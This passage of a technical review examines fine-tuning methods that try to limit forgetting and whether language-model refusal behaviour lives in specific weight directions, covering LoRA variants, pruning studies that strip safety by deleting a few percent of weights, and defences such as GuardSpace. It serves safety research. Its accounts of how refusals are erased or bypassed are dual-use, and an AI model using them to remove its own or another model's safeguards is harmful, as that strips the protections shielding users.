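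The proof is short. Let vᵢ be one of the protected input directions. The right projection sends vᵢ to zero, so ΔWvᵢ = 0 and

(W + ΔW)vᵢ = Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ

The same argument for the output directions gives (W + ΔW)ᵀuᵢ = σᵢvᵢ. Each protected component therefore keeps its input direction, output direction and strength exactly. If the layer's input is unchanged, the part of its output along the protected output directions also stays the same.

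But the protected components don't necessarily remain the strongest. OPLoRA allows the update diag(0, 50, 0), which would raise the second singular value from 1 to 51. It also allows a strong new mixture of the unprotected directions, so it doesn't rule out intruder dimensions. Because it doesn't account for the activation covariance, it doesn't protect a weak component that old inputs activate strongly.

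In a matrix 4,096 wide, the projection also holds fixed only about 6% of the entries in singular coordinates when k = 128, and less than 1% when k = 16. It would remove a much larger share of an ordinary LoRA update only if that update were concentrated on the strongest singular directions. In the layer that Wang and colleagues measured, LoRA's update showed little sign of such concentration.

Xiong and Xie found mostly small effects from OPLoRA. They trained LLaMA 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on common-sense questions, mathematics or code, and tested each model on three unrelated benchmarks. With k = 128, OPLoRA's largest lead over LoRA was five points, on the easier ARC science questions after training LLaMA 2 on mathematics. MiLoRA scored within 0.2 points of OPLoRA on that test. In the other 17 comparisons, OPLoRA's margin over LoRA ranged from −0.4 to +1.6 points.

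Most of these margins favour OPLoRA, and it often learned the new task better too, so the method looks harmless and perhaps slightly helpful. Xiong and Xie give no scores for the original models, so it is unclear how much forgetting OPLoRA prevented. After training LLaMA 2 on common-sense tasks, OPLoRA with k = 16 and LoRA also have identical scores on all three old-ability tests but different new-task scores, which looks like a copying error.

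Xiong and Xie measure interference by the share of the update's squared size that lies along the top k output directions. This measure misses changes on the input side, so the first matrix above would score zero even though it changes the response to the strongest input. OPLoRA scored slightly above zero because its code uses a fast, approximate SVD, and the exact guarantee requires exact singular directions.

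### Capping the adapter's singular values

SCLoRA limits the strength of an update rather than its direction. In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park write the adapter as UΣVᵀ and train all three parts. After each training step, they clip every value in Σ to between zero and a cap. A penalty keeps the columns within each of U and V close to perpendicular and close to length one, so the values in Σ act as singular values.

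The cap is a quantile of the pretrained matrix's singular values, set by q. The quantile is apparently counted from the largest value, because low values of q give the loosest cap. With q = 0.5 the cap is the median singular value, and with q = 1 it is the smallest.

Wi and Park based this design on the "Fisher overlap" between old and new tasks. A Fisher information matrix records how strongly a model's predictions respond to changes in its weights. They split the weights of RoBERTa into groups of singular components, from strongest to weakest, and rebuilt partial weights from each group. For each group they computed one Fisher matrix on BookCorpus, part of the pretraining data, and one on a GLUE task. After scaling both so that their diagonals sum to one, the overlap is

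overlap = tr( (F₁F₂)^(1/2) )

The overlap is 1 if both tasks are sensitive to the same weights in the same proportions, and 0 if they depend on entirely different weights. For two weights with sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.5 on one task and 0.9 and 0.1 on the other, it is √(0.5 × 0.9) + √(0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.89.

On every GLUE task, the overlap fell steadily from the strongest group to the weakest, which is why Wi and Park want to adapt the weak components. But if weights have high overlap, changing them for one task is also likely to affect the other, and low overlap doesn't show that a component needs to change. A network rebuilt from only its weakest components may also barely work, so its sensitivities may be a poor guide to those of the complete model.

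The cap doesn't steer the adapter towards weak components either. An update whose strength is below the cap can still lie entirely along the strongest pretrained direction. However, OPLoRA allows the adapter to add a component stronger than the principal ones, and the cap can prevent this.

LLaMA 2 7B forgot less with SCLoRA than with LoRA when trained on common-sense questions, and it also learned the new task better. Its accuracy on that task was 81.0% with SCLoRA and 77.6% with LoRA. Its perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, rose from 7.6 to 10.7 with SCLoRA and to 15.3 with LoRA.

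Wi and Park also tested which parts of the method matter. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MRPC (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing) and on SST-2 (classifying film reviews), then measured its accuracy on BookCorpus, which had been 61.6% before fine-tuning.

| Version | BookCorpus after MRPC | BookCorpus after SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 3.8% | 32.4% |
| LoRA with perpendicularity penalty | 3.1% | 39.4% |
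| Penalty and trainable Σ, no cap | 17.6% | 49.7% |
| Cap and trainable Σ, no penalty | 28.3% | 45.7% |
| SCLoRA (all three) | 32.0% | 51.3% |

New-task accuracy varied by little more than a point on MRPC and by less on SST-2, so these comparisons are between methods that learned the new task about equally well. Without clipping, SCLoRA kept about nine tenths of its advantage over LoRA on SST-2 and about half on MRPC. Clipping helps, but training the singular values separately under the penalty seems to matter as much or more.

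MiLoRA retained less than LoRA on both tasks, with 2.5% after MRPC and 27.2% after SST-2. CorDA retained 14.3% and 29.4%, but Wi and Park calibrated it on the new task, so these figures do not show how well CorDA's mode for protecting old knowledge works.

### What the SCLoRA theorem establishes

Wi and Park support the cap with a theorem about how plausible the new weights are, given the pretraining data. Let Δ be the change in the weights and F the Fisher matrix for the pretraining data. They approximate the log probability by

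log p = f₀ − ½ΔᵀFΔ

where f₀ is its value at the pretrained weights. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of F, which is the model's sensitivity in its least sensitive direction. Then ΔᵀFΔ is at least λ times the squared length of Δ. That squared length is the sum of the squared singular values of the change, so the bound should be

log p ≤ f₀ − ½λ(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²)

The theorem instead has

log p ≤ f₀ − λ√(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²)

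The proof uses the length of Δ where it should use the squared length, and then drops the factor of one half, so the printed bound can fail when the length is below 2. For example, if F is the identity and the only singular value is 1, the log probability falls by 0.5, but the printed bound requires a fall of at least 1. Lengths in this range occur in practice. In one query matrix, the change had length 0.94 after SCLoRA, compared with 3.81 after LoRA.

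The algebra is easy to correct, but a more serious problem is that λ, the smallest eigenvalue of F, is usually close to zero. A large network usually has directions in which changing the weights hardly changes its predictions, and some have no effect at all, such as the matched rotations of the value and output matrices that Zhu and colleagues used. If λ is zero, even the corrected bound becomes log p ≤ f₀, which holds however large the adapter grows. Wi and Park keep only the diagonal of F, but the smallest of its millions of entries is likely to be tiny too.

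The bound also points the wrong way for its purpose. It gives the least damage that a change of a given size must do, while a protective method needs a limit on the most damage it can do. The same reasoning provides one if Λ, the largest eigenvalue of F, replaces the smallest:

log p ≥ f₀ − ½Λ(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²)

This supports a cap, since smaller singular values reduce the worst case, but the limit can be very loose. If F has eigenvalues 100 and 0, a change of length 1 can lower the log probability by anything from 0 to 50, depending on its direction.

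Wi and Park measured much less forgetting after a larger update, so the size of an update alone does not predict how much a model forgets. LoRA's largest singular value was 12.1 after fine-tuning on SST-2 and only 3.4 after MRPC, yet the model kept 32.4% accuracy on BookCorpus after SST-2 and 3.8% after MRPC.

### What the protection costs

Restricting the adapter usually makes it less able to learn. CorDA's second mode, for users who don't mind forgetting, takes its samples from the new task and trains the largest components. On LLaMA 2 7B, this mode scored 53.9% on GSM8K, compared with 44.6% for the mode that protects knowledge. On Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA-Null v2 scored 53.3% on GSM8K at rank 128, while v1, which also trains A, scored 58.8%. Raising the rank of v2 to 252 increased its GSM8K score to 57.9% but lowered TriviaQA from 50.2% to 49.1%. Tang and colleagues explain that a higher rank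 forces the adapter to include directions that old inputs use.

SCLoRA showed no such loss of accuracy, but it trains more slowly. One pass through MNLI took 129 minutes, against 106 for LoRA.

CorDA and LoRA-Null also need sample data, and the choice of samples determines what they protect. Suppose W = diag(10, 1, 0.1), the sampled questions use only the second and third input directions, and programming prompts use the first. LoRA-Null would then place a rank-one adapter on the first direction, the strongest in the matrix, because no sample used it. Training could change the model's response to programming prompts by any amount while the guarantee for the sampled questions still held.

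Something like this may have happened in Xiong and Xie's experiments. After fine-tuning on common-sense questions, Qwen2.5 7B solved 58.6% of the programming problems in MBPP with LoRA, 59.2% with OPLoRA at k = 128, and only 19.8% with LoRA-Null. Missing code samples can't fully explain the drop, because MiLoRA uses no samples and scored 2.6%. LoRA-Null and MiLoRA both move part of the pretrained matrix into the adapter, while LoRA and OPLoRA keep all of it frozen. All the methods used the same training settings, which may have suited adapters that start at zero.

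An engineer can add code or other text to the samples, but each added kind of input leaves fewer unused directions for the adapter. To protect refusals, the samples would presumably need to include harmful requests. The papers on these four methods include no test of whether the fine-tuned models still refused such requests, although other researchers have applied projection to safety behaviour.

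## Whether safety behaviour occupies its own directions in the weights

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning a chat model even on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken its refusals, though less than harmful data does. An engineer who wants to prevent this by freezing the part of the model that produces refusals has to find that part first.

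Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Each cell below shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, then its percentage accuracy on the MMLU exam questions.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
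|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, full fine-tuning | 6.2 / 68.6 | 75.4 / 55.0 | 71.2 / 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6.2 / 68.6 | 2.4 / 68.2 | 44.8 / 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5, full fine-tuning | 7.3 / 74.3 | 63.6 / 69.7 | 57.9 / 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 7.3 / 74.3 | 4.5 / 74.2 | 9.1 / 71.7 |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which is hard to reconcile with the first row. Llama lost nearly 14 points on MMLU after 100 examples and ended close to the 25% expected from guessing. The second row supports their description better, because after 5,000 examples with LoRA, MMLU fell only three points while unsafe answers rose from 6% to 45%.

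The damage also varies widely between models. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two small chat models on 100 school mathematics problems. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Qwen3 1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.42, while Llama 3.2 3B rose only from 1.11 to 1.38.

### Three claims about a safety subspace

Researchers often explain this fragility by saying that safety lies in a small subspace. That can mean any of three things:

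- **Safety is low-rank.** A few directions account for most of the refusal behaviour.
- **Safety is separable from usefulness.** Those directions matter for refusals but not for ordinary tasks.
- **Safety lies in the principal or the minor components.** The directions sit at one end of the pretrained matrix's ordered list of singular values.

None of these claims implies another. If refusals in the earlier example, W = diag(10, 1, 0.1), depend only on the component with strength 1, safety is low-rank but lies in neither the strongest component nor the weakest. If arithmetic also depends on that component, safety is not separable from usefulness either. PiSSA and MiLoRA choose what to freeze by singular value, so they can protect refusals by design only if the claim about principal or minor components is true.

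### Deleting what only refusals need

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for parts of Llama 2 chat models that refusals need and ordinary tasks do not. One version of their search scores individual weights. The other works with ranks. It passes safety examples through a layer, takes the SVD of the layer's outputs and keeps the strongest output directions. It then does the same with ordinary instructions. If Πₛ is the projection onto the safety directions and Πᵤ the projection onto the useful ones, the part to delete is

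ΔW = (I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W

Suppose refusals use output directions 1 and 2, while ordinary tasks use 1 and 3. Πₛ keeps the first two rows of W. Ordinary tasks also use direction 1, so I − Πᵤ then removes the first row, leaving only the second to delete.

The regions they found made up only about 3% of the weights or 2.5% of the ranks. Removing them badly damaged safety but left the models' usefulness largely intact. According to Springer and colleagues' summary, removing a random 3% of the weights had a negligible effect.

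This is good evidence that some directions matter more for refusals than for other tasks. The region's small size is weaker evidence that refusals use few directions, because the formula discards every direction that ordinary tasks also use. If a layer has 4,096 output directions and the researcher counts 4,000 as useful for ordinary tasks, at most 96 (2.3%) can remain, however many directions refusals use.

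Freezing these regions did not preserve safety during later fine-tuning. As in the earlier example of an adapter cancelling a frozen component, changes to the surrounding weights may have altered the regions' input or outweighed their output. A model may therefore stop refusing even if a region it needs for refusal is unchanged.

### Testing the directions that alignment changed most

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that safety behaviour does not occupy a distinct linear subspace of the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's to get the change that alignment training makes to a matrix. They then took the SVD of that change and treated its strongest output directions as the candidate safety subspace.

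They then fine-tuned five chat models from the Llama and Qwen families on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update that lay along some of the alignment directions, and added that part back to the chat model. As a control, they kept the part that lay along the same number of random directions. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is on GSM8K, and harmfulness is a score from 1 to 5 that another language model gave to answers on AdvBench.

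| Model | Maths accuracy, before → whole update | Alignment quarter / random quarter | Harmfulness, before → whole update | Alignment quarter / random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 / 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 / 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 / 1.50 |
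| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 / 1.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 / 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions amplify useful and harmful training alike. That holds for the two smallest models. In the other three, the alignment quarter carried clearly more of the harmful change than the random quarter, but the difference in mathematics was only one point, which is within sampling error. So in larger models, the directions that alignment changed most may have some special connection with safety, but they are far from specific to it, since they also carried a good part of the mathematics gain on Llama 2.

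In both useful and harmful training, the share of the update's squared size along the alignment directions grew in proportion to the number of directions kept. The share along random directions grew the same way, so the measure was uninformative.

Next they fine-tuned on a mixture of four parts mathematics to one part harmful answers, and deleted the part of the update that lay along the supposed alignment directions. Maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Deleting the alignment directions lowered maths accuracy more than deleting random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. This kind of filter therefore makes the model safer mainly by undoing the fine-tuning.

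The printed numbers for this experiment need some caution because the table captions describe keeping the directions instead of removing them. For Llama 2 7B, the harmfulness scores for alignment and random directions are also identical at all five settings, which looks like a copying error. Two checks still support the general finding. In the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models, MMLU accuracy stayed level at every setting, and the models refused no more than about 6% of harmless prompts, so neither general damage nor blanket refusal explains the harmfulness scores.

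Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the largest changes it makes to the weights may have little to do with refusing. To address this, Ponkshe and colleagues trained base models on safe answers alone, repeated the tests and got the same results. But that training had produced little safety behaviour to locate. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official chat model.

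### Comparing whole subspaces

If a safety subspace existed somewhere else in the weights, alignment and harmful training should both act on it, in opposite senses. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. For two sets of k₁ and k₂ perpendicular directions, stored as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂,

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

with the Frobenius norm. The overlap is 1 if one set lies entirely inside the span of the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Random sets in d dimensions overlap by max(k₁, k₂)/d on average.

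All pairs of updates overlapped more than random ones. The largest overlap was between useful and harmful fine-tuning, not between harmful fine-tuning and alignment. This held in every layer of all five models, and in a Llama 3.2 1B model that the team had aligned with a different method, DPO. The experimental design could explain part of this result, because the useful and harmful runs started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, whereas the developers' alignment training did neither. The design is a weaker explanation for the result from the models trained on safe answers. Their update overlapped more with the update from mathematics than with the one from harmful answers, even though the safe and harmful answers came from the same dataset, BeaverTails.

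A measure of overlap between whole subspaces can easily miss a small shared one, though. If two updates each have 500 main directions and share five that control refusals, those five add only about 0.01 to the overlap. This comparison is therefore compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that a few percent of a matrix matters mostly for refusals.

The same problem affects the test on activations. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded hidden states for 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, then compared the subspaces that the hidden states span. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the one for mathematics. Overlap cannot establish their conclusion that safety is not linearly separable. For example, two harmless prompts could have activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two harmful ones (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both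 pairs span the whole plane, so their overlap is 1, yet the sign of the first number separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in a chat model's activations that stops refusals when removed and causes them when added. Ponkshe and colleagues accept this result but argue that a direction that controls refusals in one finished model may shift during further training and may also affect other abilities. This is a fair objection to freezing the direction, but it is a narrower claim than the one in their title.

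### Why an update may not stay away from safety directions

Springer and colleagues argue that training drifts into the sensitive directions because its path bends, even if those directions are few and the engineer has found them. By chance alone, fine-tuning on mathematics should hardly change the weights along so few directions. A random update to a model with n weights has, on average, only d/n of its squared length in a given d-dimensional subspace. For 1,000 directions among three billion weights, that is one part in three million.

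Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. After training for a short time t, roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, gradient descent has moved the weights by

−t g + ½t² Hg + smaller terms

Even if g is perpendicular to every sensitive direction, Hg may not be. Springer and colleagues call this curvature coupling. The distance moved along the sensitive directions then grows as t². Near the start, the damage is roughly half the sensitivity times the square of that distance, so they conclude that the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴. At that rate, training twice as long would do 16 times the damage, which might look like a sudden collapse.

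The quartic law does not follow from their two theorems, because the bound on damage has an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The law fails, for example, in a model with two weights, x and y, whose safety loss is ½(y − x²)² and whose fine-tuning minimises −x − 2xy from the starting point (0, 0). At that point the safety loss is sensitive only to y, and the fine-tuning gradient, (−1, 0), is perpendicular to the y direction. The path then bends, as the theory predicts, and reaches about (t, t²). By the law, the damage should be at least about t⁴/2. But x² has grown by nearly the same amount as y, so the real damage is about t⁸/2, which is about 10,000 times smaller at t = 0.1.

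The same example still supports the practical warning: sensitive directions can change as the weights move, so a projection computed only once may end up protecting the wrong ones. Suppose an engineer removes every change to y because y was the sensitive direction at the start. The weights can then move only along (t, 0), and the damage is t⁴/2, far more than without the protection.

Whether this happens in language models remains open, because Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling, which they think would take too much computation, although computing Hg itself takes only two gradients a short distance apart. Their experiments test other parts of the theory. For each feed-forward matrix, they used 100 safe answers to estimate a Fisher matrix, the same sensitivity measure that Wi and Park used for SCLoRA. A few eigenvalues dominated, but some of that concentration is automatic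 because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

They also scored each finished update by how far it lay along the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, the score separated harmful-looking datasets from benign ones, with one exception, but after LoRA it showed no clear relation to harmfulness. They suggest that intruder dimensions may have shifted the directions that matter.

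Guo and colleagues provide a rough test of how much the initial direction matters. After training on 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. A second way of picking examples gave 66.7%. Starting in a safer direction reduced the damage, but most of it still occurred.

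### Whether fine-tuning erases refusals or bypasses them

Guo and colleagues propose that, after benign fine-tuning, the model still detects harmful requests but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. They call this a routing failure.

They also estimated Fisher matrices from 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and from 100 science questions with correct answers. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for safety and 27% for science. The comparison with an equal-sized science sample makes this better evidence of low rank than a safety measurement alone. However, nearly all refusals are worded alike, unlike answers to science questions, and similar target texts would give similar gradients whether or not safety has any special structure. A control could test for this by pairing varied harmless questions with one stock reply.

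Safety training reduced the largest Fisher eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the largest eigenvalue in the last layer's down-projection rose 11.2-fold for safety and 1.2-fold for science. Guo and colleagues interpret this rise as the source of the fragility, but it could also result from the lost refusals. They compute the gradients on fixed refusal texts, and these gradients are small when the model already gives the texts high probability. In the simplest case, the gradient for a token to which the model gives probability p is proportional to 1 − p. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the squared gradient rises a hundredfold. This doesn't explain why the middle layers became less sensitive during the same fine-tuning, so the location of the change may still be informative.

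To test for a cause, they copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. This result is little help in locating the fault, because only a normalisation step and the conversion to tokens come after the last layer. Its activation therefore almost completely determines the first token, wherever in the network the change occurred.

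The recovery experiments are more persuasive. Training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Without further training, starting the answer with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Relearning this quickly suggests that much of the old behaviour was still present. Confirming this would require testing how many examples the same recipe needs to teach refusal to a model that never had safety training. Such a model might also complete an apology with a refusal, because that is how such sentences usually continue.

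If Guo and colleagues are right, an engineer would have to protect the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Freezing the weights that recognise harmful requests would not help, because those weights already survive fine-tuning.

### Guard models

Some companies place a separate guard model in front of a chat model to classify requests as safe or harmful. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) suspected that these specialised models store safety in fewer directions and would therefore lose it more easily. They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples with LoRA at rank 8 and tested each on 20 harmful prompts. They also measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts were in the last layer's activations, dividing the distance between the two group averages by the spread within the groups.

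| Guard model | Refusals, before → after | Separation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% → 0% | 0.68 → 0.00 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 5% → 15% | 0.62 → 0.47 |

The collapse of Granite Guardian may not be specific to safety. After training, all of its answers were ambiguous, neither refusals nor harmful help. The distance between the group averages was exactly zero, so the model no longer distinguished the two groups. A numerical failure that broke the whole model would produce the same results, and Hossain and colleagues report no score for ordinary tasks that could rule this out.

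They conclude that the geometry of the activations predicts safety behaviour. The other two models fit that conclusion poorly. WildGuard refused less although its separation rose slightly, and LlamaGuard refused more although its separation fell. LlamaGuard's change amounts to two answers out of 20. The test also searches for refusal phrases, but guard models are meant to return a label, which probably explains why LlamaGuard seemed to refuse only 5% of harmful prompts before any fine-tuning. In a larger and more informative test of WildGuard, the success rate of attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% across four sets of harmful requests.

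Hossain and colleagues then added a penalty for moving activations along 32 safety directions during training. Granite Guardian again refused 75% of the prompts, and attacks on WildGuard succeeded 3.6% of the time, less often than before fine-tuning. Directions found in activations can therefore help protect safety behaviour. The experiment does not show that these directions are separable from usefulness, because without scores on the new task we can't tell whether the penalty hurt performance on it.

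### Whether safety lies in principal or minor components

The limited evidence that safety is low-rank does not show where in the pretrained spectrum safety lies. A direction in a Fisher matrix is a pattern of changes to all the entries of a weight matrix, and that pattern can have any rank. For W = diag(10, 1, 0.1), adding the same small amount to all three diagonal entries is a single direction, yet it changes the strongest, middle and weakest components equally. Safety could therefore depend on every singular component even if the Fisher matrix is low-rank.

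The other methods leave the same gap. Wei and colleagues ranked directions by a layer's outputs on sample text, which depend on the inputs as well as the weights. Ponkshe and colleagues took the SVD of the weight change produced by alignment, whose strongest direction could match a weak component of the pretrained matrix, or none in particular. Hossain and colleagues worked with activations. Staats and colleagues warned that removing small singular values might destroy alignment, but they did not test safety.

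Researchers could test this by splitting a chat model's weight matrices into components grouped by singular value and measuring how much each group contributes to refusals and to ordinary answers. They could then fine-tune adapters that start from each group on the same harmless data, stop training each at the same accuracy on the new task, and count the refusals that remain. Measuring the frozen directions again after training would show whether the adapters had changed them.

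## Whether freezing or projecting protects safety during fine-tuning

Freezing the pretrained weights is not enough to protect safety. LoRA freezes all of them, but chat models often stop refusing harmful requests after LoRA fine-tuning. Several teams have found more unsafe answers even when the training data was harmless. How much safety a model loses depends on the model, the data and the length of training.

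Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used LoRA with several adapter settings to train four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and reading questions with checkable answers. After each of five passes through the data, they tested the models on 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common. By the last pass, when task accuracy was usually highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training. Qwen3 4B had become safer, and only Llama 3.2 1B gave more harmful answers on average than before training.

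A developer who trains a larger model on a narrow task may therefore lose little safety with plain LoRA. Training on general instructions seems riskier, since Llama 3.1 8B lost many of its refusals when Guo and colleagues trained it on Alpaca with LoRA.

Full fine-tuning did more damage in that experiment, but Guo and colleagues did not compare models at equal task accuracy, and Alpaca has no standard accuracy test. No study seems to have controlled for this yet. The closest ones add safety training to models that already have other abilities. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) teaches reasoning models to refuse, then tests their reasoning. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and they kept more of their reasoning ability. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also reports little loss of general ability when LoRA adds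 refusals. Because both papers trained the models to refuse last, their results don't show whether existing refusals survive later fine-tuning on other tasks.

### GuardSpace

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, combine freezing with projection in a method called GuardSpace, and also test each part alone. The method has five steps:

1. Run 520 harmful requests from AdvBench through the chat model and record the inputs that reach each weight matrix W.
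2. Split W into pieces and rank them by CorDA's method, which takes account of how strongly these inputs use each piece.
3. Start an adapter, B₀A₀, from the 128 lowest-ranked pieces.
4. Run a second set of 520 harmful prompts, find the input directions they never use, and build the projection P onto those directions.
5. Freeze W′ = W − B₀A₀P and train B and A, with the layer computing (W′ + BAP)x.

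Each input x is multiplied by P before it reaches the adapter. For any input in the second set, Px = 0, so the adapter adds nothing to the output, whatever the values of B and A. Suppose W = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and the inputs from harmful prompts have nonzero values only in their first two coordinates. Then P = diag(0, 0, 1), and training can change only the third column of W. The input (1, 0, 0) still gives (10, 0, 0) after training.

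If P were exact in every adapted layer, this protection would extend through the whole network, because each layer would receive the same input as before training and pass on the same output. The model would therefore start its answer to each sampled prompt exactly as it did before. Later words in the answer could still change, because their inputs come from the answer itself. Training could also change the response to a new harmful request if its inputs used other directions. In the toy matrix, for example, training can change the response to (1, 0, 1) through its third entry.

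The guarantee is exact only if the prompts never use the input directions in P. As with LoRA-Null, there may be no unused directions, because the sampled inputs could span every dimension. P then has to include directions that the prompts use slightly, which makes the guarantee approximate.

### Freezing and projection tested separately

For their ablation, Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 900 GSM8K problems mixed with 100 harmful examples. They then used a moderation classifier to assess the model's answers to harmful prompts that were not in the training data.

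| Version | Harmful answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Freezing only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projection only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both (GuardSpace) | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Projection produced nearly all of the safety gain. Almost all the harmfulness scores in the paper are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 test prompts. On that estimate, freezing alone led to ten fewer harmful answers than LoRA, and adding freezing to projection changed the count by only four. Chance could explain both differences. LoRA's harmfulness score fell from 56% to 34% when the share of harmful training examples rose from 10% to 15%, then climbed to 60% at 20%, so results seem to vary a lot between runs.

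The comparison with LoRA may understate the benefit of freezing. The LoRA baseline had rank 8 and adapted only the query and value matrices, while the freezing-only adapter had 128 components and so could change the model more. Even so, the model gave harmful answers more than half the time when all its supposedly safety-relevant components were frozen.

Freezing fails here, as in MiLoRA, because nothing confines the adapter to the components it started from. Without the projector, the attack success rate rose above 20% after six or seven of eight passes through the data, while with the projector it stayed close to its starting level.

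After fine-tuning on purely harmless GSM8K data, 8.8% of answers were harmful with plain LoRA and 2.8% with GuardSpace, with accuracies of 24.6% and 26.0%. AsFT, an earlier defence that penalises updates that deviate from the direction of alignment training, was about as safe as GuardSpace (2.4%) but reached only 23.2% accuracy. GuardSpace's advantage over other methods therefore appears mostly when the training data contains harmful examples.

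GuardSpace also kept harmful answers near 3% on Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, compared with 30% and 50% for LoRA. But on Gemma, both methods lowered GSM8K accuracy, from 77.2% before fine-tuning to 70.2% with GuardSpace and 69.8% with LoRA.

Another of the team's experiments bears on whether refusals depend on minor components. They deleted up to 1,024 components from each matrix. When they ranked components by singular value alone, the larger deletions made attacks succeed much more often. When they based the ranking on harmful prompts, attack success stayed between 1.8% and 5.2%. The increase under the first ranking does not show that safety lies in the minor components, because deleting the 1,024 weakest also ruined LLaMA 2 7B's ordinary predictions when Yang and colleagues tried it, and a model that can't produce coherent text can't refuse reliably either. The harmful-prompt ranking also had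 an advantage, because the sample used for the ranking and the test both came from AdvBench.

### Freezing along harmful inputs

Freezing can work better when the frozen numbers correspond to directions that harmful inputs use. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 2 7B model trained to refuse, froze the individual weights most relevant to safety and fine-tuned the rest. They averaged the success rates of direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals).

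| Frozen during fine-tuning | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| 10% of the original weights | 34.0% |
| 30% of the original weights | 21.4% |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.4% |
| 10% of the weights in new coordinates (WSR-Tune) | 14.7% |

WSR-Tune passes harmful prompts and their refusals through the model and finds the main directions U of the inputs to each layer. It rewrites each layer's weight matrix W as WU, so that each entry gives one output's response to one of those directions. It then freezes the entries to which the loss on safe answers is most sensitive and trains the others.

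Whether freezing preserves a model's output on harmful inputs depends on the coordinates in which the weights are frozen. Suppose a single output has weights (1, 1) and harmful inputs point along (1, 1). The output for the input (1, 1) is 2. If an engineer freezes only the first weight, training can change the second to −1, which lowers that output to 0. If the engineer instead freezes the component of the weights along (1, 1), training can move the weights only along (1, −1), for example to (2, 0), and the output stays at 2.

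Freezing in these coordinates has the same effect as projection. Freezing every entry for one input direction would prevent the layer's response to that direction from changing. MiLoRA's freezing does not guarantee this. Kim and colleagues do not list task accuracy beside these attack rates, so the models with 30% and 50% of their weights frozen may have stayed safer partly because they learned less.

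### Strengthening alignment before fine-tuning

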